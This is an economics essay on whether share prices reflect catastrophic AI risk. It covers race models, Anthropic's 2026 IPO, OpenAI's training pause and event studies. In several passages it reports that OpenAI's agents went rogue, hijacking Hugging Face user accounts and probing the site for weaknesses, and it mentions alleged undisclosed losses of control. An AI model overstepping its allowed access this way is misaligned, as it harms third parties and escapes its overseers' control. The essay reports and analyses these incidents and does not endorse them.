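Someone who bet against AI companies for 30 years and lost every year would look foolish, but might have been right about the probability of a catastrophe. Economists call this difficulty the peso problem, after Mexico's currency. In the early 1970s, Mexican bank deposits paid much more interest than American ones, although the exchange rate between the peso and the dollar had not changed for almost two decades. The extra interest compensated depositors for the risk that the peso would lose value, as it did in 1976, when Mexico let it float and it fell by 46%.

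Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *Do Peso Problems Explain the Returns to the Carry Trade?*, define a peso problem as the effect on inference of unlikely events that do not occur in the sample. Suppose nobody knows whether the yearly probability of an AI disaster is 0.1% or 1%. The chance of thirty years without a disaster would be 97% in the first case and 74% in the second, so such a period would be only weak evidence for the lower probability. Rejecting a probability of 1% at the usual 5% significance level would take about 300 years without a disaster, and rejecting 0.1% would take about 3,000.

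A long period without a disaster therefore does not show whether investors should have ignored the danger or demanded extra return for bearing it. *Understanding Asset Values* (Philadelphia Fed, 2000) points out that a sound market can look flawed when its prices allow for extreme possibilities. A single disaster would not settle the question either, because an event with a 1% annual probability sometimes happens in the first year.

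Option prices can help show whether investors worry about a crash before it comes, because those who do will pay for protection. Burnside and colleagues studied investors who borrow in currencies with low interest rates and lend in currencies with high ones, a strategy that earns more than ordinary measures of risk can explain. A version that used options to limit losses earned less, as we would expect if the extra return was compensation for a rare bad event. Their estimates suggest that the loss would be moderate but would come when investors valued an extra dollar very highly.

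Rare events cannot explain every puzzling price, however. *Can Rare Events Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?* (Ghosh and Julliard, 2012) concludes that they probably cannot explain the high returns on shares, because the economic disasters on record are too small to do so unless they happen every six to ten years. Anyone who says that investors have priced in an unseen AI catastrophe should likewise say how likely and how large it is.

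Researchers can also test whether investors have priced in a disaster by comparing companies that it would hurt to different degrees. *Disaster Resilience and Asset Prices* (2020) does this for the coronavirus pandemic, and sets out how the returns of resilient and vulnerable companies should differ depending on whether investors had priced in the disaster.

| What investors do | Before the disaster | When it strikes | Afterwards |
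|---|---|---|---|
| Never price the risk | No difference | Resilient companies do better | No difference |
| Price it all along | Resilient companies earn less | Resilient companies do better | Resilient companies earn less |
| Learn about it beforehand | Resilient companies do better | Resilient companies do better | Resilient companies earn less |

Resilient companies do better during the disaster in all three cases, so a sharp fall in vulnerable shares on the day would not show that investors had ignored the risk. The useful evidence comes from the years before and after. For AI, researchers would first have to work out which companies a disaster would hurt most, with no past AI catastrophe to learn from.

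## Does competition between AI companies make risk-taking pay?

Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, 19 November 2026 (Huamani, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading*, 2026). Investors were paying mostly for a chance at a much larger market, which Anthropic had put at $30 trillion before the IPO (Karpf, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026).

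A price of this kind rewards speed. Suppose a single company will win a market worth $10 trillion to its shareholders, and one developer has a 17.5% chance of winning it. Its shares are worth $1.75 trillion, and each percentage point of that chance is worth $100 billion. If three more months of safety testing lowered that chance by one point, the testing would have to cut the developer's chance of ruin by nearly six percentage points to leave shareholders no worse off. A measure that cut the yearly risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05% would be far too small to offset the delay.

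In its filing to sell shares, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which reads this recursive self-improvement as the company's core plan. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* says that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts might call Anthropic slow and too safe, even if its caution was right.

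### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams would choose if n of them were competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

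Skill mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can win by skipping precautions when μ is small. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose first that the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth its safety level times e. But the team had a 1 in n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss are equal when:

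safety = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

In a Nash equilibrium, no team gains by changing its level of safety alone. The equilibrium level of safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises.

The risks teams take depend on what they know about each other's capability. If each team knows only its own, the weaker teams take risks to catch up. If every team's capability is public, the leader takes risks when the runner-up is close behind. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with μ = 2.

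| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The teams in the model are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. A listed company has to publish its revenue every quarter, which lets rivals see how it is doing. But such disclosure can also lower the risk. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, the chance of disaster is 56% if teams know only their own capability and 42% if they know everyone's.

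### Adding an investor

Someone who owns shares in only one of the teams gets nothing if a rival wins, so in money terms their enmity is 1, however they feel about the rival. They would value the company as:

value = prize × chance of winning × safety

Suppose the prize is $4 trillion, μ is 1, and no company knows any company's capability, including its own. Two companies would each choose a safety level of 0.5 and together be worth $2 trillion. Five companies would each choose a safety level of 0.2 and together be worth $0.8 trillion. In either case, the companies would together be worth $4 trillion if they all took full precautions, so cutting precautions to compete also costs investors money.

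A simpler example shows why neither company slows down. Two equal companies compete for the same $4 trillion, and each can rush or be careful. The winner's AI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that leaves both companies worthless if the winner rushed, and a 5% chance if it was careful. Each company has an even chance of winning if both make the same choice, but a company that rushes beats a careful one 80% of the time. The table shows what the first company is worth.

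| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | $1.9 trillion | $0.76 trillion |
| Company rushes | $2.24 trillion | $1.4 trillion |

Each company is worth more if it rushes, whatever its rival does, so both rush and are worth $1.4 trillion each. Both would gain $0.5 trillion if they slowed together, but a company that slowed alone would lose nearly half its value. With these odds, rushing would still be better for shareholders if it carried a 40% chance of disaster. Market discipline would work in this case, but it would lower the value of the careful company.

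The calculation leaves out all harm to other people, and the companies would still rush. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who normally favors free markets, argues that competition could push developers towards a fatal AI even if all of them saw the danger and would accept much less wealth to reduce it. The same reasoning applies to employees, since anyone who resigns can expect the company to hire a replacement. The essay suggests letting AI companies collude to slow down, but acknowledges that this might make them too powerful. One reader replied that any such agreement would give each company a large incentive to break it. The table shows the same incentive, since a company that cheats on a careful rival gains $0.34 trillion.

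The example may be harsher than reality because it assumes that only one company wins and that each investor owns only one company. Several AI companies might share the market, and many funds own shares in several of them and would prefer that they all slowed down.

### Danger as a source of revenue

In September 2026, some investors saw the danger of AI as a gain rather than a loss, which would have given them a reason to want less of it. Axios reports that, in their view, a serious threat makes spending on AI a necessity rather than a choice. The same month, the S&P analyst Naveen Sarma said that the end of civilization did not come up in meetings.

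Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, similarly said that month that cybersecurity was likely to become AI's next major use, because AI speeds up attacks on software and so increases demand for AI tools to protect it (郑, 2026, *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元*).

Suppose AI-powered attacks lead businesses to spend another $100 billion a year on AI defenses. A developer that won a fifth of those sales and kept a quarter of the money as profit would gain $5 billion a year. In the earlier example, its shareholders' expected loss from a catastrophe was $1 billion a year. The developer could profit on balance even if its own models made some of the attacks possible.

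This works only for dangers that customers can survive and buy protection from, and a large disaster might leave them with less money to spend. The danger also has to be visible enough to frighten buyers without leading governments to restrict the product.

Another argument is that warnings are good advertising, because a company that says its product might be too powerful is also saying that it is powerful. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence told Axios that companies want this kind of attention while promoting a share sale. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. The Chinese financial news service 财联社, in *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), described OpenAI's announcement of a training pause as the latest fashion in showing off a model's abilities.

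The evidence for either argument is thin. Two months after the warnings, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest share sale on record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The sale shows that the warnings did not scare most buyers away, but not whether buyers paid more because of them. *The State of AI* agrees that such talk has helped Anthropic stand out from competitors, but points out that a company is legally liable for the risks it describes in a prospectus. A company that wanted only publicity could get it with less legal risk.

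When investors did discuss pricing risk, they often meant risks more ordinary than catastrophe. Before the share sale, for example, the research firm PitchBook (2026) called Anthropic's lack of a credible plan for using several suppliers after 2029 "the priced risk".

### Promises to go slower

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance investors' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. This gives managers legal room to choose caution but does not reduce its financial cost. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that the company also warned its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and that progress might go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

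Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been open about the commercial pressure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote in September that a race to the bottom, driven by commercial incentives, can make AI's risks more acute, and that companies must improve their models' abilities more slowly. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators the access that an employee would have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
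2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei wrote that the second requires coordination across the industry, some of which is legally difficult without government support. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down alone. The two-company example predicts this, since evaluators reduce a company's lead only slightly, while slowing down could halve its value. In February 2026, Anthropic had also dropped a binding promise to halt development if its models outgrew its ability to control them, and replaced it with nonbinding plans.

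Rivals quickly agreed with Amodei. *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call* (Gupta, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote "we need to pace the frontier" and that Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, also backed Amodei. If two competing companies are each worth more when both slow down than when both race, the agreement served their owners as well as the public. Chipmakers had less to gain from it, and their shares fell on the next trading day. Karpf objects that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked for a slower one, and doubts that the industry should police itself.

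EconoTimes reports that at the listing in November, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take the time needed to make its systems safe and would not give in to business or political pressure. He also compared AI progress to a driver who used to go 60 miles an hour and can now go 200. He said Anthropic would "only drive at 90 miles an hour" while it worked out how to do so safely, which is less than half the possible speed but 50% faster than before.

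On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. The reasons given in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* are the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be capable of critically dangerous cyberattacks.

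The pause came after a second quarter in which OpenAI's revenue rose 18% to $6.7 billion but its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that some shareholders were disappointed that OpenAI was not catching up with Anthropic. OpenAI's new monitoring also adds a continuing expense, because it uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work uses.

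This is the best evidence that a developer will spend money and time on caution while investors are asking for growth. But OpenAI acted only after an accident had already brought it public attention. Altman also said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the delay would affect later ones. Some Chinese commenters quoted by 刘 wondered whether laboratories might use safety to explain a training run that was going badly, since outsiders cannot tell the difference.

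OpenAI did not obviously lose ground. Mowshowitz describes Astra as impressive and says Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter, when the pause took place. A short delay may therefore hurt a company much less than a single-winner model of competition implies.

### When caution could win

In the two-company example, a careful company has only a 20% chance of beating one that rushes. If that chance were at least 37%, being careful would be the better choice whatever the rival did. The disagreement about competition is largely about how high this chance is, and it might be higher than the example assumes for several reasons.

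An unreliable AI is a poor product. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the race model, a reader argued that developers will need to be safe in at least some respects for their systems to work in the real world. A model that deletes a customer's files or ignores instructions will lose sales, so work that prevents this can improve safety and be profitable. Anthropic courts business customers by emphasizing safety, according to Ortutay.

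But customers pay for the safety they want themselves. The American defense department wanted a model with fewer restrictions. After Amodei refused to remove safeguards from Anthropic's model, the department labeled the company a supply chain risk in February 2026, which in effect barred it from military work, SAN reports.

A reputation for safety may also attract staff. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices at one company spread to others. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. These examples come from Anthropic's own chief executive, who acknowledges that a company has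 more influence when it leads but that leading speeds up the whole field. According to The State of AI, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who joined Anthropic for its reputation and resigned in September, said its safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving.

SAN suggested that a premium price for Anthropic's shares would show that the market prefers safety to speed. Valuations from before the listing show no sign of such a premium. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, at most 84 times its second-quarter revenue of over $11.5 billion. They valued OpenAI at $852 billion, about 127 times its revenue for the same quarter. The comparison is rough, because the valuations come from separate funding rounds and the companies have different costs and prospects. Still, investors paid less for each dollar of Anthropic's sales, which makes it harder to argue that its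 higher total value is a reward for safety.

Fear of regulation might also restrain the whole industry. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any company's AI could lead to a public backlash and sweeping rules that hurt its own business. After the Hugging Face attack, Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action in the Senate, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026). Each company therefore has a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but less reason to be careful itself, because it would bear only part of the loss from an accident it caused. If one accident led to rules that took $100 billion off the value of each of five companies, the company responsible would bear a fifth of the total loss.

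A law that forced both companies in the example to be careful would benefit them, raising each one's value from $1.4 trillion to $1.9 trillion, so the prospect of such a law would not deter either from rushing beforehand. To make one company slow down while its rival rushed, a penalty on that company alone would have to cost it $640 billion on average. The penalties that California is seeking from OpenAI would total $5 billion if the court counted a million violations by each defendant.

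## What have AI share prices reacted to so far?

The financial press has written about AI's dangers for a decade, so economists can test whether share prices respond to them. They have found that prices respond to government policy, changes in expected sales and costly failures at particular companies. A response to catastrophic risk is much harder to find, partly because the available tests could easily miss one.

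### Ten years of newspaper articles

Shen found 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 that contained both an AI term, such as "chatbot", and a risk term, such as "threat". These were about 2% of the newspaper's articles over the whole period, but their share rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025.

Software grouped the articles into 18 topics based on which words tended to appear together. Shen read 20 articles from each topic, dropped four topics that had little to do with AI risk, and compared the wording of the other 14 with definitions in the MIT AI Risk Repository. This produced daily measures of news about four kinds of risk: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm.

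Shen then estimated each company's beta for each kind of risk, meaning how far its shares tended to move after unexpected news about that risk. Shen next calculated the monthly return from buying the fifth of companies with the highest betas and selling short the fifth with the lowest. If investors demand extra return for exposure to a risk, the two groups should earn different amounts.

Of the four kinds of risk, only misinformation showed a reliable difference in returns. Companies with high misinformation betas earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than those with low ones (about 6% to 7% a year), after adjustment for other things that predict returns, such as company size.

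The name "misinformation" is misleading, because the measure comes from a single topic whose typical words concern elections, government policy, AI regulation and online platforms. It peaked around events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, American executive orders on AI and the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 joint statement by governments on AI safety. Shen interprets a jump in the measure as a sign that the rules for AI are becoming clearer. On that reading, shares with high betas do well when policy is clear and badly when it is uncertain, so investors demand a higher return for holding them. Companies with high betas also tend to expand faster, so they may have more to gain or lose from the rules.

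The statistical support is mixed. Without the adjustments, the difference in returns was 0.43% a month, small enough to be luck. Only 24 of the 75 versions of the portfolio test that Shen ran found a significant difference, even at the lenient 10% level. A second method, which relates the betas of several thousand companies to their returns in the following month, gave a significant result in all 30 versions. But the gap in beta between the top and bottom groups shrank from 0.0915 when Shen formed the groups to 0.0044 a month later, so most of the measured exposure was probably noise.

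Shen could not test whether investors price AI safety failures. The newspaper published articles on the subject, such as "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction", but they did not form a topic that the software could match to the catalog's category for such failures. The closest risk Shen tested was malicious use, which included news about autonomous weapons and about people using deceptive prompts to bypass models' safeguards. Shen found no reliable premium for it.

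The method compares companies with one another, so it would also miss a danger that lowered all share prices by a similar proportion. Extinction risk would have roughly this effect on companies with similar growth prospects.

*Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices* (Campos-Martins, 2024) identifies times when shares in major American AI companies became volatile together, excludes events that also shook every other industry, and looks up what happened at the remaining times. The causes were acquisitions, new products, new versions of existing products, and regulation. Accidents were not among them, but as of 2024 there had been no AI accident on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in.

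Two other studies find that AI news can lower share prices or make a crash more likely. *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty* (Reyes, 2026) uses newspaper coverage to build an index of uncertainty about AI, separate from whether the news was good or bad. It finds that an unexpected rise in uncertainty lowered share prices, wages and hours worked. *AI Revolution and Crash Risks in Technology Stocks* (Polat, Cepni and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI news raises the risk of a crash in technology shares, and links this to investors' attention and their fear of missing out. Investors who fear that kind of crash are worried about paying too much for shares, and the crash could happen even if the technology were perfectly safe.

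### Companies that use AI

Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, studied how investors revalued potential corporate users of AI, excluding technology companies, after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They argue that the release persuaded investors that AI was both more useful than they had thought and more likely to get its users into trouble, for example through data breaches or discrimination.

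In their model, the yearly chance of a costly AI failure depends on how heavily a company uses AI (z) and how well it manages the risk (q), both on a scale from 0 to 1:

chance of failure = p₀ + η × z × (1 − q)²

Here p₀ is the chance of failure for a company that uses no AI, and η sets how much AI adds to it. Suppose p₀ is 1% and η is 4%. A company that uses AI as heavily as possible has a 5% chance of failure if it manages the risk very badly, 2% if its management is halfway up the scale, and 1% if it does everything right. Moving from the bottom of the scale to the middle removes three of the four percentage points that AI adds, so investors should mainly punish the companies at the bottom.

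To measure q, Ceccarelli and Wang used companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings from before the release. After adjusting for market movements, shares in the lowest-rated fifth of companies fell 2.9% from the day before the release to ten trading days after it, while those in the highest-rated fifth rose about 1%. The lowest fifth did 2.3 percentage points worse than the middle fifth, and the groups above it differed little, as the model predicts. The effect was stronger in companies more exposed to AI and came mainly from the social part of the ratings, especially the scores for privacy and data security.

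They also found that options that pay out after a very large fall in the share price became relatively more expensive for companies with weak ratings, while analysts' profit forecasts did not change. They concluded that investors had started to demand a higher return for the risk, rather than expecting lower profits. This is debatable, because investors can diversify away the risk of a data breach at one company, so they should not earn extra return for bearing it. Analysts may also forecast profits for an ordinary year and leave out a rare disaster that investors do take into account.

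Buying the low-rated companies with high AI exposure and short selling the high-rated ones would have earned about 55% over 2023 and 2024. Ceccarelli and Wang see this return as compensation for bearing the risk, but it is very large for that, and two years of an AI boom are too short a period to rule out luck.

The second test concerns AI safety more directly. In November 2023 OpenAI's board unexpectedly dismissed Sam Altman, and news reports linked the decision to disagreements over safety. Low-rated companies with high AI exposure again did worse. Investors seem to have connected a safety dispute at a developer with risks at its potential customers, but the ratings measure things like data protection, not a company's exposure to a catastrophe.

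Studies of actual failures find larger effects. Song, Deng and Wang's *Are companies better off with AI?* (2024) examined 120 AI service failures at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' value. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average abnormal fall of 21.04%, more than Morton Thiokol lost on the day of the Challenger explosion, but it covers only five American financial companies, too few to support that number. If one of them had lost 80% for an unrelated reason, it alone would account for 16 of the 21 points. The rest of the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days.

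In these cases the company that used the AI also suffered the loss, so the harm was largely private. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the official filings that the companies involved made to investors. The filings covered technical failures far more often than harm to society, and the results suggest that companies added a type of harm to their filings only where someone could hold them to account for it, as expected if investors and managers care about s × D rather than D. The study does not yet connect the incidents to share prices, so it does not show whether the harms missing from the filings cost shareholders anything.

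### How to tell one fear from another

A fall in AI shares after bad news could reflect several fears among investors. Each fear would affect different companies, so comparing which shares fell can help tell some of them apart.

| What investors fear | Shares that should fall | Shares that might rise |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | Companies that sell chips or data centers to AI developers | Their customers, who would spend less |
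| Regulation | Developers that the rules cover | Rivals that the rules leave out |
| Liability | The company responsible and its listed part-owners | Competitors, unless they expect similar claims |
| Survivable catastrophe | Companies that need a working economy, such as airlines and banks | Companies that sell protection |
| Extinction | Nearly all, especially those with distant profits | None |

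### The break-in at Hugging Face

If a developer's shares fell after its own models caused an accident, that would be good evidence that investors fear liability. But the developer in the July 2026 accident was OpenAI, which had no listed shares. In public markets, investors could act on their view of OpenAI only by trading shares in companies that owned part of it, such as Microsoft.

Very little of that opinion would show in the share price of a listed part-owner. Suppose a listed company worth $4 trillion owns a quarter of a developer worth $800 billion. If investors decide that an accident has cost the developer a tenth of its value, the company's stake loses $20 billion, or 0.5% of the company's own value. Shares in a company of that size often move 1% in a day for no obvious reason.

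A rough formula gives the number of similar events a researcher would need to detect an effect. If the effect is m and the typical unexplained daily movement is σ, averaging over N events reduces the noise to σ ÷ √N. The effect stands out once it is about twice the remaining noise:

N = (2 × σ ÷ m)²

If σ is 1% and m is 0.5%, the researcher would need 16 such accidents. So investors might have thought much less of OpenAI after the break-in even if Microsoft's shares had hardly moved.

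Which day to study is also unclear. Researchers cited in CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) say OpenAI's agents had hijacked user accounts at Hugging Face and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, but this became public only on 16 September. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI did not disclose most of its other losses of control. If so, investors could not have reacted to them.

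### Monday, 14 September

Amodei called for slower AI development on Saturday, 12 September. On Monday the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks shares in chip companies, fell 5.86%. Nvidia fell 3.36%, which 郑 put at more than $170 billion of market value. But later that morning Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4% (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*).

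Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, attributed the difference to who pays for data centers. If AI stopped improving so fast, Nvidia would lose orders, but Alphabet and Microsoft could stop building and collect the profits from what they already have. Amazon did something similar after the pandemic, when it cut back on new warehouses and its cash flow surged.

Investors had other bad news. Oil had passed $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year American government bonds touched 5%, and the Federal Reserve looked likely to raise interest rates that week. Higher rates hurt shares whose profits lie far in the future, so they probably explain part of the fall in chip shares, but not all of it. If chip shares normally move twice as far as the market, the market would have had to drop almost 3% to explain the whole fall, which seems unlikely given that three of its largest companies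 rose. The split between chipmakers and their customers was not perfect, since Amazon fell about 1.6%.

The pattern best fits a fear of lost sales. Investors who feared liability or strict rules for developers would probably have sold Alphabet and Meta, which develop advanced models themselves. Investors who had become more afraid of extinction would probably have sold nearly everything. Fear of extinction would also push bond yields up, but expensive oil and rising inflation explain the rise in yields more simply.

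The news may also have both raised and lowered fear of catastrophe, because Amodei warned that AI was dangerous and proposed to make it safer. In the earlier example, removing a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction would raise a typical share price by about 2.5%. Alphabet rose by almost that much, but relief about extinction would have lifted chipmakers as well.

Luria doubted that a slowdown was coming, because no developer had announced a halt to training. If investors agreed, the fall in chip shares understates how far they would drop in an actual slowdown. For example, if investors gave a slowdown a one in five chance, then leaving aside the other news, a 5.86% fall would imply that they expected chip shares to lose about 29% if it happened. Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought that Meta and other developers would use any pause by OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up, and pointed out that China was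 not slowing down. If he is right, a slowdown might shift sales between companies without reducing the total much.

Shares in CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, rose 13.85%. Amodei's call had followed alarming demonstrations of how well AI models could hack, so investors may have expected businesses to spend more on security. Other news about the company might explain part of a rise that large. If the demonstrations explain the rise, investors took at least one AI danger seriously and responded by buying shares in a company that protects against it.

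Prices from the rest of that week would be hard to interpret because the Federal Reserve's decision was due and the report that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face since May came out on Wednesday. A one-day window avoids both events, but it leaves investors little time to work out what a slowdown would mean.

### Anthropic's first two weeks on the market

Anthropic's listing on 19 November created a share price for a company that does little besides develop advanced AI. Its prospectus had warned of "existential risks to humanity", but this does not seem to have put buyers off. The earlier terms were 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or at most $64 billion, according to press reports relayed in AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The company's banks sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion, which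 CBS News called a record. The banks then bought another 147 million shares under an option (Anthropic, 2026), bringing the total to about $93.5 billion.

Buyers may still have thought there was some existential risk. Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly because investors can sue over what it leaves out, and Anthropic's leaders had talked about catastrophe for years, so investors learned little from the warning. In the worked example of a trillion-dollar developer, a 0.1% yearly chance of ruin lowered the share price by only about 1%. Buyers could have applied that full discount and still paid $83.

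The shares then moved by far more than 1%.

| Date | Share price | Other news |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Opened at $111.50, closed at $97.17 | Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3% |
| 24 November | Closed below $83 after a third day of falls | Technology shares had been falling for weeks |
| 27 November | Rose 10.98% to about $92 | American indexes rose |
| 30 November | Rose 15.86% to $106.45 | Amodei's essay; Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45% |
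| 2 December | $112.71 at 10:20 a.m. | AMD, a chip supplier, was up 2.5% |
| 3 December | Reached $123.18 during the day | Debate over AI and encryption |

The first-day prices are from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). American indexes hit seven-month lows that day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), which makes the 17% gain more impressive. But new shares often jump on their first day because banks tend to set the offer price low. Anthropic's shares traded as low as $73.85 during the following week. The price for 2 December is from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026).

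The largest jump came on 30 November, the day Amodei published an essay proposing limits on using AI models to build their successors. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic would start with a 14-day limit of its own, and it had already delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, even ones a company used only internally.

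If investors saw caution mainly as lost ground in a race, this should have been bad news for the shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) gives the day's rise, and CNBC, as relayed by AiSeek, the closing price of $106.45. (Some reports give $102.32, a price from the early afternoon.)

An event study of the jump would be unreliable because Anthropic had traded on only six earlier days, too few to show how its shares normally move with the market. If its shares normally move twice as far as the Nasdaq Composite, the abnormal return was about 13%. Most of the jump therefore came from something other than the general market, but it could have had several causes.

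Technology shares were recovering that day. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026) cites Associated Press figures showing that the chip companies Micron and Broadcom rose 7.3% and 4.9%, and warns that the timing does not prove the essay caused the rally. Anthropic's shares had also risen almost 11% on the trading day before the essay. On 30 November they opened at $96.63, already about 5% above Friday's close. Minute-by-minute prices, like those that show how investors reacted to the Challenger explosion, would show whether the shares moved when the essay came out.

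Another possible cause was speculation about encryption. According to AiSeek, the New York Post reported that investors expected Anthropic to announce that it had used its technology to find a way to break post-quantum encryption, which is meant to protect things like bank transfers and diplomatic cables even against future quantum computers. The speculation had gone on for days, so it could explain Friday's rise as well as Monday's.

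The essay could still have hurt the share price. Monday's jump added roughly $260 billion to Anthropic's value. If investors thought the delay would cost the company $100 billion, or about 6% of its value, the other news must have added $360 billion, which is possible in a week when the shares moved this much. Or investors may have liked the proposal, since a law that slowed every developer might benefit Anthropic. But no one had introduced a bill based on the essay, so investors had little reason to change their valuation much.

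Anthropic's shares closed at their highest price so far on the day it announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. This weakens the claim that investors immediately punish any developer that slows down. It provides much less evidence about catastrophic risk. If the typical unexplained daily movement is 10%, a researcher would need 400 similar events to detect a 1% change.

On 3 December the shares reached $123.18, 48% above the offer price and already past the $120 that Ives had forecast on Monday for the end of the year. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026), investors were weighing a push by technology companies for stronger encryption, and a statement from American agencies that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to current encryption. The agencies' reassurance may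 have helped the shares by making a crisis, and the regulation that would follow, seem less likely. But if the rumors about encryption had lifted the shares since late November, investors were paying more for Anthropic because its models might be able to break a system that protects banks and their customers. Other companies would pay most of the cost of replacing that system.

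## When have investors made companies more careful?

In June 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency first published how much toxic waste individual factories were releasing. Congress had ordered this in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Manufacturing plants had to report their releases to a database called the Toxics Release Inventory if they had at least ten full-time employees and handled more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical. The program did not limit how much they could release.

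On the day the pollution figures came out, shares in the reporting companies fell by more than market movements would explain, according to *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995). The average loss was $4.1 million per company, which would be 0.4% of the value of a company worth $1 billion. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in the same industry.

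This is one of the best cases for market discipline because conduct changed as well as share prices, and because most of the harm fell on people living near the plants rather than on customers or lenders. The companies also cut their emissions without any new limit on them, but the share prices may not have caused the cuts.

### Did the price falls clean up the factories?

Reported toxic releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, found that much of the fall at oil refineries was a by-product of older rules limiting other pollutants, such as sulfur and nitrogen oxides. When refineries spent more on controlling those pollutants, their toxic emissions fell too. Refineries also released less toxic waste, relative to their size, in states that had set their own targets for reducing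 it.

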